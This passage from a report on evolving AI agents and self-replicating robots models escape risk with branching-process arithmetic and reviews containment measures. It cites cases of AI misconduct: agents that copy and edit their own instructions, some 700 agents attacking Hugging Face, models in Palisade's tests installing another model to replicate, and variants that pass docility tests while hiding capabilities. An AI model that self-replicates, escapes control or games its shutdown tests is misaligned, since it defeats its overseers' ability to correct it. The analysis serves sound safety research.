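Few official documents or company policies have gone this far. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be intolerable, but they could define these by capabilities, risk estimates, safeguards or other factors. Koessler and colleagues found that year that AI companies had no clear limits for how likely and how severe a harm could be. The thresholds in the policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind described capabilities. OpenAI called its thresholds "risk thresholds",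 although they gave no likelihood of harm. Companies had mostly chosen their thresholds by asking whether a capability could lead to a disaster, not how likely that was. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given self-replication less weight in their policies, so a model could become much better at copying itself without crossing a threshold for that ability.

The EU AI Act's article on codes of practice for general-purpose models calls for measures that are proportionate to the risks and take account of their "severity and probability". Another article requires the residual risk of high-risk AI systems to be acceptable. Neither article sets a maximum probability of harm, so a company and a regulator could agree on an estimate of 1 in 10,000 and still disagree about whether the system complies.

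An assessor must also decide what to compare the risk with. Criminals already carry out cyberattacks without AI, so Koessler and colleagues would usually count only the increase in risk that an AI system causes. A system that escapes human control would be a new danger, so the whole risk would count. Koessler and colleagues warn against treating competitors' future systems as part of the background. If every company assumed that a rival would release something just as dangerous, each could report almost no increase in risk, and they might all release their systems.

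Koessler and colleagues prefer capability tests partly because the results are more certain than risk estimates. This advantage shrinks in an evolving population, because an accurate result can soon be out of date, as it would have been for the customer-service agent in Shao's experiments. Repeated tests can also select for variants that have a capability but do not show it, as Ofria's test did.

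### Conditions for systems that can evolve

Capability thresholds apply to one system at a time, but no agent can start a lineage without the means to copy itself, however capable it is, and a modest agent may have those means. In a July 2026 letter, Rana and Singh therefore call for an "evolvability risk assessment" in addition to existing checks, which would examine the whole deployment for five properties. The company with the scheduler, described at the beginning of this report, has all five.

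| Property | What assessors would look for | The company's coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | Agents that copy themselves or start new instances | They start more agents |
| Heredity | Lasting prompts, memories, tools, code or policies | Each new agent gets an instruction file |
| Variation | Rewriting, retraining, merging models or making tools | Agents edit the file before copying it |
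| Selection | Rewards, benchmarks, market success, survival or evasion | Fast agents get more server time |
| Access | Browsers, command lines, cloud services, robots or an institution's workflows | They work on the company's servers |

Rana and Singh would also require developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering instructions, memories, tools, the reward models used in training, and the settings of each deployment. The records would also cover merged models and adapters, which are small sets of extra parameters that change how a model behaves. If hasty agents began to spread through the company, its staff could use the records to find the first edited file and every agent that inherited it. Without them, staff might delete only the agents they had noticed.

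Release would depend on six conditions:

- agents cannot obtain cloud computing on their own;
- agents cannot deploy themselves without supervision;
- every variant carries a digital signature that people can revoke;
- agents run in a sandbox, a restricted environment separate from other systems;
- an independent system logs risky uses of tools;
- the agents pass shutdown tests that developers specified in advance.

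The tests would check whether an agent still accepts correction in situations unlike its training. Rana and Singh argue that deception matters more when deceptive variants can persist and spread, so testing a single model for deception is not enough.

Rana and Singh call their conditions "explicit thresholds", but these don't measure how likely harm is. Most are prohibitions or requirements that a system either meets or does not, and a system that meets all six might have a one-in-a-thousand or a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a disaster. They also don't say how strong each of the five properties must be, or how many a system must have, before it requires stricter control.

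An assessor who can establish that one of the four ingredients of evolution is absent has ruled out evolution in that deployment, which is a firmer conclusion than most estimates of AI risk can support. But the presence of all four is only weak evidence of danger. Avida has all four, and its organisms are harmless because they cannot reach anything outside their simulated world. Access is therefore the most informative of the five properties for judging how much damage a population could do.

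Agents that lack a property the assessment looks for can still be unsafe in other ways. About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face without leaving any known descendants. An assessor who asked only whether they could form a lineage might have passed them, although the release conditions on sandboxes and logging would still have been relevant. The assessment works best for dangers that come from reproduction and selection, so Rana and Singh want to add it to existing checks rather than replace them.

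When regulators could not calculate a risk, they have often limited something they could measure instead. Britain's Health and Safety Executive limits the concentration of harmful substances in workplace air because scientists seldom know how likely a given exposure is to cause a particular disease. Chrysotile asbestos is an exception, since researchers have estimated how the risk of death from lung cancer rises with exposure. For other substances, officials may look for a dose that causes no observed harm, then add a safety margin for poor data or for differences between animals and people. Concentration works as a substitute for risk because scientists have evidence of what happens at different doses.

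No such evidence exists for evolvability. Nobody knows whether a deployment with three of the five properties is ten times or a million times safer than one with all five, or how much safety each release condition adds. For now, the conditions are closer to HSE's rule that a machine with dangerous moving parts must have a guard even if it runs only briefly. HSE requires the guard without waiting for a risk estimate. But it knows from experience that guards prevent injuries, whereas some of Rana and Singh's conditions have little history of use with evolving agents.

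The conditions can therefore justify refusing a release more easily than approving one. An agent that rents its own servers without supervision breaks a clear rule, and a regulator can stop it without calculating its risk. An agent that meets every condition has passed a minimum standard, but its remaining risk is still unknown. If many developers kept lineage records in the same form, researchers could compare how often unsafe traits appeared and spread under different restrictions, and begin to learn which conditions reduce the risk and by how much.

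## How risk adds up over copies and years

A developer could meet all six of Rana and Singh's release conditions and still produce, once in many millions of copies, an agent that gets around them. How much that matters depends on how many copies the population makes and for how long. Anyone who knows the risk from a single copy can estimate the total with simple arithmetic.

### From one copy to a century

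Suppose a population makes N copies a year for T years, and each copy has a chance u of being an escape variant. Some escape variants will crash or lose their server before they make a copy, so let s be the chance that an escape variant's lineage becomes established, meaning it grows too large to die out through bad luck.

Biologists use the same two steps for microbes in a worsening environment. In *Adapt or perish* (2020), a mutant rescues its population only if it appears and then takes over before the population goes extinct. The chance that one copy starts an established escape is therefore u × s. The chance that it doesn't is 1 − us, and the chance that none of the copies made in T years does is (1 − us)ᴺᵀ. When us is small, this is almost exactly exp(−NusT), where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The chance of at least one established escape is then

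P = 1 − exp(−NusT)

Suppose a company keeps a thousand agents running, and each runs for about nine hours, then starts one successor and shuts down. The company makes about a million copies a year. If one copy in 100 million is an escape variant and one escape variant in ten founds an established lineage, then Nus is 1,000,000 × 0.00000001 × 0.1 = 0.001 established lineages a year.

| Years | Chance of an established escape |
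|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

Time adds to the risk only because more copies are made. Making a hundred million copies in one year carries the same 9.5 per cent risk as making a million a year for a century. If the company started at a million copies a year and doubled its output every year, it would make just over a billion in the first decade. The ten-year risk would then be 64 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if output stayed at a million a year.

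Many regulators accept a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for an individual. Applying that figure to established escapes would limit Nus to 0.000001. With a million copies a year, the product us could be at most one in a trillion per copy. If s stayed at 0.1, no more than one copy in 100 billion could be an escape variant, a thousandth of the proportion in the example. Anyone who thought an escape might kill many people at once would want a stricter limit.

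Uncertainty about u usually makes the overall risk higher than the middle estimate suggests. Suppose three values seem equally likely: one in 10 billion, one in 100 million and one in a million. Over a century, the risk of an established escape is 0.1 per cent at the lowest value, 9.5 per cent at the middle one and almost 100 per cent at the highest. The average is about 37 per cent, nearly all of it from the highest value. A company that reported only its middle estimate would understate the risk by a factor of about four.

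### Which lineages die out

To calculate s, mathematicians use a branching process, a model in which each member of a lineage leaves a random number of copies, independently of the others. The average is the reproduction number, R. A lineage dies out if its first member leaves no copies, or if it leaves some and all of their lineages die out too. When the number of copies follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern of events that occur at random at a steady average rate, this reasoning leads to the equation

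s = 1 − exp(−Rs)

The equation can't easily be rearranged to give s, but you can find s by trial and error. When R = 1.5, substituting 0.58 for s on the right-hand side gives 0.58, so about 58 per cent of such lineages survive.

If R is one or less, the only solution is zero, so the lineage is certain to die out. The exception is a lineage in which every member leaves exactly one copy. R is then one, but chance plays no part and the lineage continues for ever. The thousand agents in the example reproduce this way, since each starts one successor and shuts down.

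Survival is less likely when some members leave many copies and most leave few. *Evolution and emergence of novel human infections* (Arinaminpathy and McLean, 2009) gives 1/Rⁿ as the chance that a disease with R above one dies out after starting from n cases, so an outbreak that starts from a single case has a survival chance of 1 − 1/R. In this kind of model, some patients stay infectious much longer than others. Escaped agents would probably differ in a similar way, because one server's owner might delete an intruder within the hour and another might not notice it for months.

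| R | Survival chance, Poisson copies | Survival chance, uneven copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.1 | 18% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 33% |
| 2 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 94% | 67% |

The example's s of 0.1 therefore describes lineages that barely grow, with an R between about 1.05 and 1.11. If escape variants had an R of 2, the yearly risk would be five to eight times higher.

At least one lineage is also more likely to survive when several agents escape together. At an R of 1.1 with uneven copies, one agent has a 9 per cent chance of founding a surviving lineage, while a group of ten has a 61 per cent chance of founding at least one.

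Arinaminpathy and McLean count a disease as having emerged once its chance of dying out by itself is below one in a million. By that standard, a lineage with an R of 2 is established when it has 20 members, and one with an R of 1.1 when it has 145. A lineage that doubled every nine hours would reach 20 members in less than two days. People could still remove it after that, but it would almost certainly not die out by itself.

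These models assume that a lineage never runs short of places to spread. In *Emergence failure of early epidemics*, Breban (2024) states the condition for diseases, which is that few people are infected and the number still susceptible is practically unlimited. For agents that need servers with powerful graphics processors, R would fall as they used up the vulnerable machines. A lineage could therefore become established and then stop growing at a few hundred members.

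### What failing lineages leave behind

A control that holds R below one guarantees that every escaped lineage ends, but a lineage can have many members first. Starting from one agent, the expected total is

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

A lineage averages ten members in total if R is 0.9, and a hundred if R is 0.99. Each member is another chance for a mutation that raises R above one.

In *The role of evolution in the emergence of infectious diseases*, Antia, Regoes and colleagues (2003) studied diseases that jump from animals to people. They showed that an environmental change that raises R, say from 0.5 to 0.9, cannot cause an epidemic by itself, but it lengthens the chains of infection, and the chance that the pathogen evolves an R above one can increase markedly. In *Evolutionary dynamics of escape from biomedical intervention*, Iwasa, Michor and Nowak (2003) asked how likely a population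 is to produce escape mutants when it faces a drug or vaccine strong enough to wipe it out. Their multi-type branching process gives every variant its own reproductive rate and allows mutation to turn one into another along any network of steps.

The table shows results from a simple version of such a model for one escaped agent. One copy in a thousand carries a useful change, the number of copies each agent makes follows a Poisson distribution, and the fully adapted variant has an R of 1.5. Where the lineage needs two changes, the first alone brings no advantage.

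| R of the original lineage | Average members in all | Chance of lasting growth if one change is enough | Chance if it takes two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 140 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 in 1,700 | 1 in 1.7 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1 in 200 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1 in 40 | 1 in 500 |

A safety team that cut R from 1.5 to 0.9 would stop the growth, but cutting it further to 0.5 would make lasting growth about nine times less likely if one change were enough to cause it, and nearly eighty times less likely if it took two. The benefit of requiring several changes also shrinks as R approaches one. *Pathogen evolution in the emergence of infectious disease outbreaks*, a guide to software for these calculations, reproduces Antia's results with up to four intermediate variants. Each extra step lowers the chance of an epidemic, but the differences almost vanish once the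 original variant's R is slightly above one.

Failed lineages do not always give warning of one that will succeed. Arinaminpathy and McLean simulated a pathogen that gained almost nothing from its first few adaptations and then reached an R of 2 with the last. In one run, it entered the human population 6,173 times before it took hold, and only 0.16 per cent of the outbreaks exceeded two cases. When the intermediate adaptations raised R gradually, outbreaks grew larger before the pathogen emerged, which health officials could notice. Software escapes could follow either course. If an agent needs several abilities at once to survive outside, there might be thousands of short-lived escapes, and the last one before a disaster might look much like the rest.

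So far each lineage has started from a single escape, but a working population may keep producing them. Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, writes the number of unauthorised agents as

Uₜ₊₁ = RUₜ + F

where Uₜ is the number in generation t and F is the number of new arrivals from the authorised population in each generation. When R is below one and F is constant, the number settles at F/(1 − R). If 20 agents a day got out of the company's system, and each left an average of 0.9 copies before staff deleted it the next day, there would be about 200 unauthorised agents on any given day. Over a year, this would come to some 73,000 agents, each with its chance of a useful mutation, although every lineage was dying out.

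If the authorised population grows and its leaks grow in proportion, the unauthorised population eventually grows at the same rate. At 1 per cent a day, it would multiply nearly 38-fold in a year. The staff could truthfully report that no escaped lineage sustains itself, even as the number of escaped agents they have to delete rises every week. To reduce that number, they would have to close the leak as well as delete agents faster.

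Speed also matters in a shutdown. *Adapt or perish* reports that the faster conditions deteriorate, the higher the mutation rate microbes need to adapt in time to avoid extinction. If staff cut R (the average number of new copies each agent makes) to 0.9, a thousand unauthorised agents would still lead to about 9,000 more copies before dying out. Cutting R to 0.5 would reduce this to about 1,000.

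### Whether a small yearly risk makes disaster certain

If the yearly chance of an established escape stays at 0.1 per cent, the chance of avoiding one for T years is 0.999ᵀ. This falls to 50 per cent after about 690 years and to 1 per cent after about 4,600. With any constant yearly risk above zero, the chance of avoiding an escape eventually approaches zero.

The cryptographer Martin Hellman (1985) applies this reasoning to nuclear war in *On the Inevitability and Prevention of Nuclear War*. He compares nuclear deterrence to Russian roulette, in which a player has a one-in-six chance of dying at each pull of the trigger and a 97 per cent chance of dying within 20 pulls. He treats global war as an "absorbing state", one that the world can enter but never leave. An escaped population that nobody could remove would also be an absorbing state.

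But Hellman goes too far when he claims that disaster is certain even if the probability varies with time. Let p₁ be the risk in the first year, p₂ the risk in the second, and so on. The chance of surviving for ever is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃) …

As long as no single year brings certain disaster, this product stays above zero if the sum p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … is finite, and falls to zero if the sum grows without limit. The yearly risk therefore has to fall fast enough to keep the sum finite, but it never has to reach zero.

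Suppose the company's yearly risk is 0.1 per cent for the first decade, then halves at the start of every later decade. The risks by decade are roughly 1 per cent, 0.5 per cent, 0.25 per cent and so on, which add up to 2 per cent for all time. If the risk instead fell smoothly, halving every ten years, the total would be about 1.5 per cent. ASPI Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes a similar calculation by Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb. If the chance of nuclear war were 1 per cent this year and fell by a fifth each year, the total would be 5 per cent.

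A yearly risk can also fall towards zero too slowly to prevent eventual disaster. If it were 1 per cent in the first year, half of 1 per cent in the second, a third of 1 per cent in the third and so on, the risks would add up without limit, and disaster would eventually be certain. Cadotte uses the same series as an example for escapes, in which the unauthorised population dwindles to nothing but the total number of unauthorised agents over all time is infinite. With these yearly risks, however, the chance of disaster would be about 5 per cent after a century and still only 13 per cent after a million years. Someone deciding whether to release a population this decade should care more about the risk over the next century or two than about whether the sum is finite.

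The article in ASPI Strategist objects to arguments like Hellman's because the risks of different years are not independent. It argues that war was less likely in 1963 because the Cuban missile crisis had brought it so close in 1962. This is a good objection to assuming a constant risk, but the product is still valid if each p is the chance of disaster in that year given that none has happened before. Companies might likewise tighten their controls after a frightening escape, but they might also relax them after a long quiet period, and the yearly risk would then rise.

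The yearly risk from evolving machines is roughly N × u × s, the number of copies times the yearly risk from each. It falls only if safeguards reduce the risk per copy faster than the number of copies grows. If better safeguards halved the risk per copy every decade while the number of copies grew by 10 per cent a year, the total yearly risk would still rise by 2.6 per cent a year. The chance of an established escape within a century would then be 38 per cent, compared with 9.5 per cent if neither the safeguards nor the number of copies changed.

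Shutting down the population is another way to make the sum finite. If the company ran its agents for 20 years at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year and then shut them all down, its total risk would be about 2 per cent, the same as if it ran them for ever and halved the yearly risk every decade. The shutdown would require no technical progress, but people would have to be willing and able to carry it out.

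Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, point out that halting development is not always safe. If a dangerous technology already exists, further development can lower the total risk, because it brings solutions sooner and makes people rich enough to pay for safety. A rule that froze both the company's output and its safeguards would leave a risk of 0.1 per cent every year. But a developer who has not yet released a population can keep N at zero. The argument for continuing is stronger if self-sustaining lineages are already loose, or if others would release them anyway, because stopping would not remove the danger.

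### Where the arithmetic fails

Engineers often get a very small u by multiplying the failure rates of several safeguards. *Building pyramids against the evolutionary emergence of pathogens*, which models viruses that attack bacteria, does the same for a virus that needs two independent mutations to overcome its host's defences. The rate for both mutations is about the product of the two separate rates. If the company's agents have two safeguards and each fails independently in one copy in 10,000, both fail in one copy in 100 million, which is the u of the worked example. But if a single edit to a shared settings file disables both safeguards in one copy in a million, the yearly risk rises from 0.1 per cent to nearly 10 per cent, even though each safeguard, tested separately, fails no more often than before.

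*Decision pathways for genetically modified phosphate-solubilizing bacteria* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same problem in engineered soil bacteria, where one mutation could get past two layers of containment that share a genetic switch. The paper proposes three independent layers and assumes that each fails once in 100 million copies. It calculates an escape probability of 3 × 10⁻¹³ for ten billion bacteria over a thousand generations. That figure doesn't follow from the paper's formula, which gives the chance that at least one layer fails somewhere in the population, and with these numbers that chance is almost 100 per cent. The chance that all three layers fail together in at least one copying over the whole period is about 10⁻¹¹.

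Even 10⁻¹¹ would be too optimistic if layers could fail one at a time. In a population of ten billion, about a hundred bacteria would lose any given layer in each generation. If they suffered no disadvantage, they would multiply, and their descendants would need only two more failures. The same would apply to agents that lost one of three safeguards but kept working normally. Multiplying the failure rates is safe only if inspectors find and remove agents with one broken safeguard before the others fail.

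Selection can also change u even if no agent's own failure rate changes. Suppose that 0.1 per cent of the company's agents are hasty and produce an escape variant in one copy in a million, while the rest do so in one copy in 100 million. If hasty agents leave one and a half times as many copies per generation as the others, they will make up half the population after 17 generations, which takes less than a week at nine hours a generation. The average u will then be 46 times higher, and the yearly risk will have risen from 0.11 per cent to about 5 per cent. An estimate of u therefore needs an expiry date, which for fast-breeding software could fall before the assessment is finished.

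Deliberate redesign is harder to fit into the formula. A random mutation either helps an agent escape or doesn't, but a capable agent can look for a way out, learn from failed attempts and tell others, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did. New models can also change the odds abruptly, as successive versions of Claude did in Palisade's tests. If a company put a new model into all of its agents overnight, last year's count of escapes would be little help in estimating the risk the next day.

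Shared knowledge makes escapes come in clusters. Suppose a population averages ten escapes a year and s is 0.1. If the escapes are independent, the chance that at least one becomes established is 63 per cent a year. If instead there are no escapes in 99 years out of 100, and a thousand agents find the same way out in the remaining year, the average is still ten, but the yearly chance of an established escape is only about 1 per cent. The formula would then greatly overstate how often escapes become established. When agents did escape, though, staff would face a thousand of them at once, and a plan for tracking down single agents would be of little use.

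The formula also counts established escapes regardless of how much harm they do. An escaped lineage might only use some spare storage and annoy a few system administrators. If only one established lineage in a thousand caused a disaster, the yearly risk of disaster in the worked example would be one in a million instead of one in a thousand. But an established lineage would keep copying and changing, so assessors couldn't treat the one in a thousand as fixed. Their estimate would have to cover what the lineage might become for as long as it survived.

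Other harms don't require an escape. Robots can pull stones out of houses while their owner controls every copy. In that case u could be zero, and the formula would give a risk of zero however much damage the robots did.

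## Measures that restrict reproduction, inheritance and selection

Selection cannot build up changes in a population of machines if the machines cannot reproduce, if their offspring inherit no differences, or if those differences do not affect how many descendants a machine leaves. Engineers have proposed ways to create each of these conditions, but have hardly tested them. Biologists have built similar safeguards into bacteria and yeast and have measured how often they fail.

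### Reproduction centres

Eiben and colleagues would let robots reproduce only in a central facility, where 3D printers and robot arms build the offspring. The staff would know how many robots they had made, could limit the number per day, and could test each one before releasing it. They could also halt evolution by shutting the facility down. A daily limit reduces the risk because the chance that a robot escapes and founds a lasting lineage rises with the number built. If one robot in a billion would do so, a facility that built 100 robots a day would have about a 1 in 27,000 chance each year of producing such a robot.

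Restricting reproduction to one centre works only while robots cannot reproduce elsewhere. Preventing that would become harder if ordinary workshops acquired similar equipment, or if a rival opened a second centre with looser rules. For software agents, the equivalent is a single service that starts every new agent. The company with the scheduler could set one up by withdrawing its agents' permission to start others, but an agent that could open a cloud account could still start new agents there without using the service.

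Closing a reproduction centre prevents births but leaves the existing robots running. In a design called the EvoSphere, robots come out of a birth clinic, learn to use their bodies in a nursery, and then enter an arena where only the successful ones may reproduce. Ellery and Eiben note in *To Evolve or Not to Evolve* that the EvoSphere's kill switch stops reproduction but leaves earlier generations running. If the robots last five years, people will have to live with the final generation for five years or find another way to switch it off.

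In 2012, Eiben and colleagues described two controls. A kill switch shuts the whole system down, while a "freeze switch" stops further evolution once the robots have the properties people want. Closing a reproduction centre acts as a freeze switch. The group also considered keeping evolving populations in sealed laboratories, as biologists do with dangerous germs, but this would rule out robot companions, medical robots inside the body and any others that have to work outside the laboratory.

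Ellery and Eiben rejected centralised reproduction as impractical in 2019. They were designing machines to build an industry on the Moon out of local materials, and they wanted exponential growth. If each machine builds two others per generation and all of them keep working, one machine becomes 1.6 million after 13 generations. A centre that built 100 a day would take almost 44 years to match that. Two years later, Eiben and other co-authors put such a centre first in their list of controls. Both judgements can be right, because exponential growth is useful on an empty Moon but hazardous near a town. However, anyone who wants that growth on Earth will have a reason to oppose a centre.

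### Supplies that only people can provide

People could also let machines reproduce anywhere but withhold a material that each new machine needs. Ellery and Eiben chose salt because sodium and chlorine are scarce on the Moon, and the machines could not make motor magnets, clear glass or silicone without them. Tungsten, nickel, cobalt and selenium would come from a central mine near the Moon's south pole. People could therefore stop reproduction by withholding either the salt from Earth or the materials from the mine. Ellery and Eiben warn that supply hubs become bottlenecks as the population grows, and that controlling reproduction with salt would not be possible on Mars.

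Cutting off the salt supply reduces the population slowly if the machines recycle. Suppose they recover 90 per cent of the salt from machines that wear out and have no other source. Each generation can then be at most nine-tenths the size of the one before, so the population cannot grow, but it may take 22 generations to shrink by 90 per cent. Any stockpile of salt adds to the delay.

Salt would be useless as a control on Earth because it is everywhere. Advanced processors would be a better choice because few factories can make them, though robots could take them from other devices. Software agents can depend on a model that runs only on its developer's servers, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face depended on OpenAI. An agent built on an open-weight model needs only a suitable computer, which many people can supply.

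### Limits on the number of generations

Most human cells can divide only about 50 times, because the caps on the ends of their chromosomes, called telomeres, get shorter with each division. Ellery (2022), in *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, proposes a similar counter for the lunar machines. Each machine carries a strip of blank memory cells. Before it builds a copy, it physically removes one cell from its own strip, and it gives the copy a strip of the same reduced length. A machine whose strip has run out cannot reproduce. If each machine builds r others per generation, the population after g generations is

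P = (1 + r)ᵍ

With r = 2 and g = 13, this gives the 1.6 million machines of the earlier example. But the limit on generations restricts the population only if r stays the same. If the machines began to build three offspring per generation, 13 generations would produce 67 million. The design therefore needs a second counter to limit offspring, and Ellery acknowledges that a fault in this counter could lead to uncontrolled reproduction, as in cancer. As a backup, he suggests a stored computer virus that would disable any machine that started a third copy in one generation. But the virus would have to detect the third copy, so a fault in the counting could disable both the limit and its backup.

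If the counter's strip fails to shorten in one copy in a million, there is an 80 per cent chance that this happens at least once while the population grows to 1.6 million. The faulty lineage would go on growing after all the others had stopped. To bring the chance below 1 per cent, the counter would have to fail no more than about once in 160 million copies.

Cancer also shows that there can be more than one way round a counter. Ellery reports that 85 to 90 per cent of human tumours produce telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Most of the others lengthen their telomeres by a different process, which tumours can also switch to when a treatment blocks telomerase. Machines need not be as vulnerable. A cancer cell only has to switch on a gene it already has, because the body needs telomerase to keep its reproductive cells going. Engineers could leave out any means of lengthening the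 strip, so that a lineage would have to acquire one from scratch.

### Copying without errors

Engineers can make random copying errors extremely rare. Ellery and Eiben would protect a machine's genetic instructions with the error-correcting codes that spacecraft use. The simplest kind stores each bit (a 0 or a 1) several times and goes by the majority. If each stored copy has a chance p of being wrong, the chance that the majority of three copies is wrong is about 3p², because at least two must be wrong. With five copies, at least three must be wrong, and the chance is about 10p³.

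Ellery and Eiben give one in a million as a typical error rate in spacecraft communications. The table uses that figure for a machine whose instructions are a billion bits long.

| Stored copies of each bit | Chance that the majority is wrong | Chance that a new machine inherits an error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million | Almost certain (about 1,000 errors) |
| 3 | 3 in a trillion | 1 in 330 |
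| 5 | 1 in 100 quadrillion | 1 in 100 million |
| 7 | 3.5 in 100 billion trillion | 1 in 29 trillion |

Once there are three copies, each extra pair adds the same amount of memory but makes an inherited error about 300,000 times rarer. Ellery and Eiben suggest five copies, though more efficient error-correcting codes exist. With seven copies, a population that built a million machines a year could expect one inherited error in 29 million years, if nothing corrupted several stored copies at once.

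Engineers can also build machines that won't run altered instructions. A digital signature is a short code calculated from the instructions with a secret key, and each machine checks that the two match before it starts. Without the key, neither a random error nor a deliberate edit will produce a match. Another option is a design so brittle that every mutation stops the machine from reproducing. Ellery and Eiben point out that some programs in Avida copy themselves but cannot evolve, because no mutated version can make further copies.

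Machines can inherit differences that are not in the file they are copied from. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey of designs for such machines, quotes a warning from C. Phoenix that a badly built robot arm might build other arms with the same fault "even with an unchanged blueprint". The same can happen to software agents. In the experiments by Shao and colleagues, a coding agent came to refuse far fewer harmful requests because of notes it had stored. Its language model stayed the same, so a signature on the model would have remained valid. To stop this kind of inheritance, people would have to check or erase everything that a parent passes on, including its memories and tools.

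These calculations cover only accidental changes. An intelligent system that can design machines might deliberately write new instructions for its successor, and error correction would then preserve the new design as faithfully as the old one. Requiring a signature would stop the successor only on machines that check signatures. The successor could also be a different system rather than a modified copy. In Palisade's tests, Claude and GPT models installed a Qwen model rather than themselves, so protecting Claude's parameters against mutation would have made no difference. The chance of a deliberate redesign depends on whether the system can get hold of a computer or workshop outside people's control, and whether it would try. An error rate can't be used to estimate either.

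Ellery and Eiben would also limit the machines' abilities. They would fix the connection strengths in each machine's neural networks so that it could not learn after construction, and give it a radio that can only receive, so that machines could not pool their computing power. Fixing the connections has a drawback even on the Moon, because each network needs some adjustment to small differences between manufactured circuits. Near people, a machine that cannot learn might be safer but would also be less useful. This restriction is also harder to apply to a language-model agent, which can learn from written notes while its connections stay fixed.

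### Changing what selection rewards

Eiben and colleagues propose that staff check every newborn robot's goals before it leaves the reproduction centre, for example to confirm that it does not aim to reproduce anywhere else. This check would take place before the robot has learned anything. According to the 2012 paper on embodied evolution, new robots are expected to go through a period of learning, because an inherited controller may not suit an inherited body, and engineers could let robots pass on what they learn. A robot could then pass its test at birth, acquire a dangerous habit at work and pass it on to its offspring, so the centre would have to test parents again before they reproduced.

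A centre can also reward robots by letting them reproduce. Eiben's group proposes that every robot carry a recorder, like an aircraft's black box, to keep robots from evolving to hide their operating data. If the centre accepted only robots with complete records as parents, robots that recorded less would leave fewer offspring instead of more.

Breeders could reward docility in the same way, but the effect depends on how they score it. If they add points for docility to points for collecting stone, a robot that gains 20 points by collecting more stone can lose 15 by ignoring an order to stop and still score higher overall. If they instead set a pass mark for docility, collecting more stone cannot make up for failing it. Either method can select for robots that are docile only during the test, as Ofria's experience with Avida suggests. Ellery and Eiben see promise in more prescriptive fitness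 formulas, and cite unpublished work that evolved a planetary rover's chassis using a formula based on how wheels grip soil in place of the environment. Ellery and Eiben do not know how to build such a formula into machines that reproduce by themselves, since the real environment would then determine which ones survive.

A more drastic measure is to give every agent the same server time and exactly one successor, so that hasty agents leave no more descendants than careful ones. Edits would still accumulate. If one careful agent in a thousand switched to the quick tests in each generation and none switched back, half the population would be hasty after 693 generations, or about 260 days at nine hours a generation. Without the quota, hasty agents could reach half in less than a week, as in the earlier example, so the quota would give the staff far more time to notice. But useful edits would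 have no advantage either, so the company would lose the benefit of evolution. The quota also would not bind an agent that escaped.

### Escape rates in engineered microbes

Engineered microbes provide the best measurements of how such safeguards perform. *A robust yeast biocontainment system with two-layered regulation switch* reports a US National Institutes of Health guideline that fewer than one cell in 100 million should escape a safeguard built into an organism. To measure the escape rate, researchers usually spread a known number of cells on a plate that lacks whatever the cells are supposed to need, and count the colonies that grow anyway.

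A genetic kill switch is a safeguard that makes a cell poison itself outside the laboratory. *An engineered bacterium auxotrophic for an unnatural amino acid* describes a strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli* that contains a toxin and can make the antidote only when people supply a synthetic amino acid. About one cell division in 71,000 produced an escapee. Mandell, Lajoie and colleagues (2015), in *Biocontainment of genetically modified organisms by synthetic protein design*, explain that toxins are a weak safeguard because they burden the cell, so mutants that inactivate them grow better and take over. Machines could have the same problem if a kill switch used power or sometimes went off by mistake, because machines with a broken switch would do better than the rest.

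Another safeguard is to make a microbe depend on a nutrient. Biologists did this in the earliest days of gene cloning with an *E. coli* strain called χ1776, which, according to *Recent advances in synthetic biosafety*, could not make two substances it needed to live. *Synthetic biology approaches to biological containment* explains that this method is weak because other organisms contain the same nutrients and the genes for making them. When Mandell and colleagues added the remains of dead bacteria to the growth medium, strains that depended on natural nutrients got enough of them to multiply, but strains that depended on a synthetic nutrient did not.

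Two teams published strains of the synthetic kind in 2015, the first of their type according to Harvard Medical School's *Biological safety lock for genetically modified organisms*. Farren Isaacs's team at Yale altered three essential genes, and *Genetic Code Expansion*, a later review, reports that the escape rate was too low to detect. Mandell's team at Harvard used a computer to search 13,564 positions in 112 essential proteins for places where a bulky artificial amino acid called bipA would fit and natural ones would not. Without bipA, the redesigned proteins should fold badly and the cell should die. The team then tested designs for six proteins in living cells.

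More recently, *Titrating bacterial growth and chemical biosynthesis* reported similar results for the soil bacterium *Bacillus subtilis*. The table compares these strains with the NIH figure, though only approximately for the toxin strain, because its researchers counted escapees per cell division.

| Safeguard | Measured escape | Compared with the NIH guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Toxin with a controlled antidote, *E. coli* | 1 in 71,000 divisions | About 1,400 times too high |
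| One natural nutrient, *E. coli* | 9.0 in a billion cells after 7 days | Just below the limit |
| Two natural nutrients, *E. coli* | 8.8 in a billion cells after 7 days | Just below the limit |
| Synthetic amino acid, *B. subtilis* | Less than 3.7 in 10 billion cells after 15 days | At least 27 times below |
| Synthetic amino acid in two or three enzymes, *E. coli* | None detected after 14 days; limit of 2.2 in a trillion cells | At least 4,500 times below |

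The last result, no detected escapees, comes from a test of roughly 450 billion cells. A 100,000-litre industrial tank with a billion cells per millilitre could hold as many as 220,000 escapees without contradicting it. But escapees are often weak. Mandell and colleagues took escapees from an earlier strain, which had two redesigned enzymes, and mixed 100 of them with each ordinary bacterium. The ordinary bacteria took over within eight hours. Escapees from a strain with a single, weaker dependence kept growing under the same conditions. A second safeguard can therefore lower both the chance that a lineage escapes and the chance that it survives afterwards.

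Bacteria can survive without bipA only if a chance mutation lets them, whereas an AI system might work out how to make whatever people were withholding. The measurements are therefore a better guide to machines that vary at random than to machines that can plan.

### When safeguards fail together

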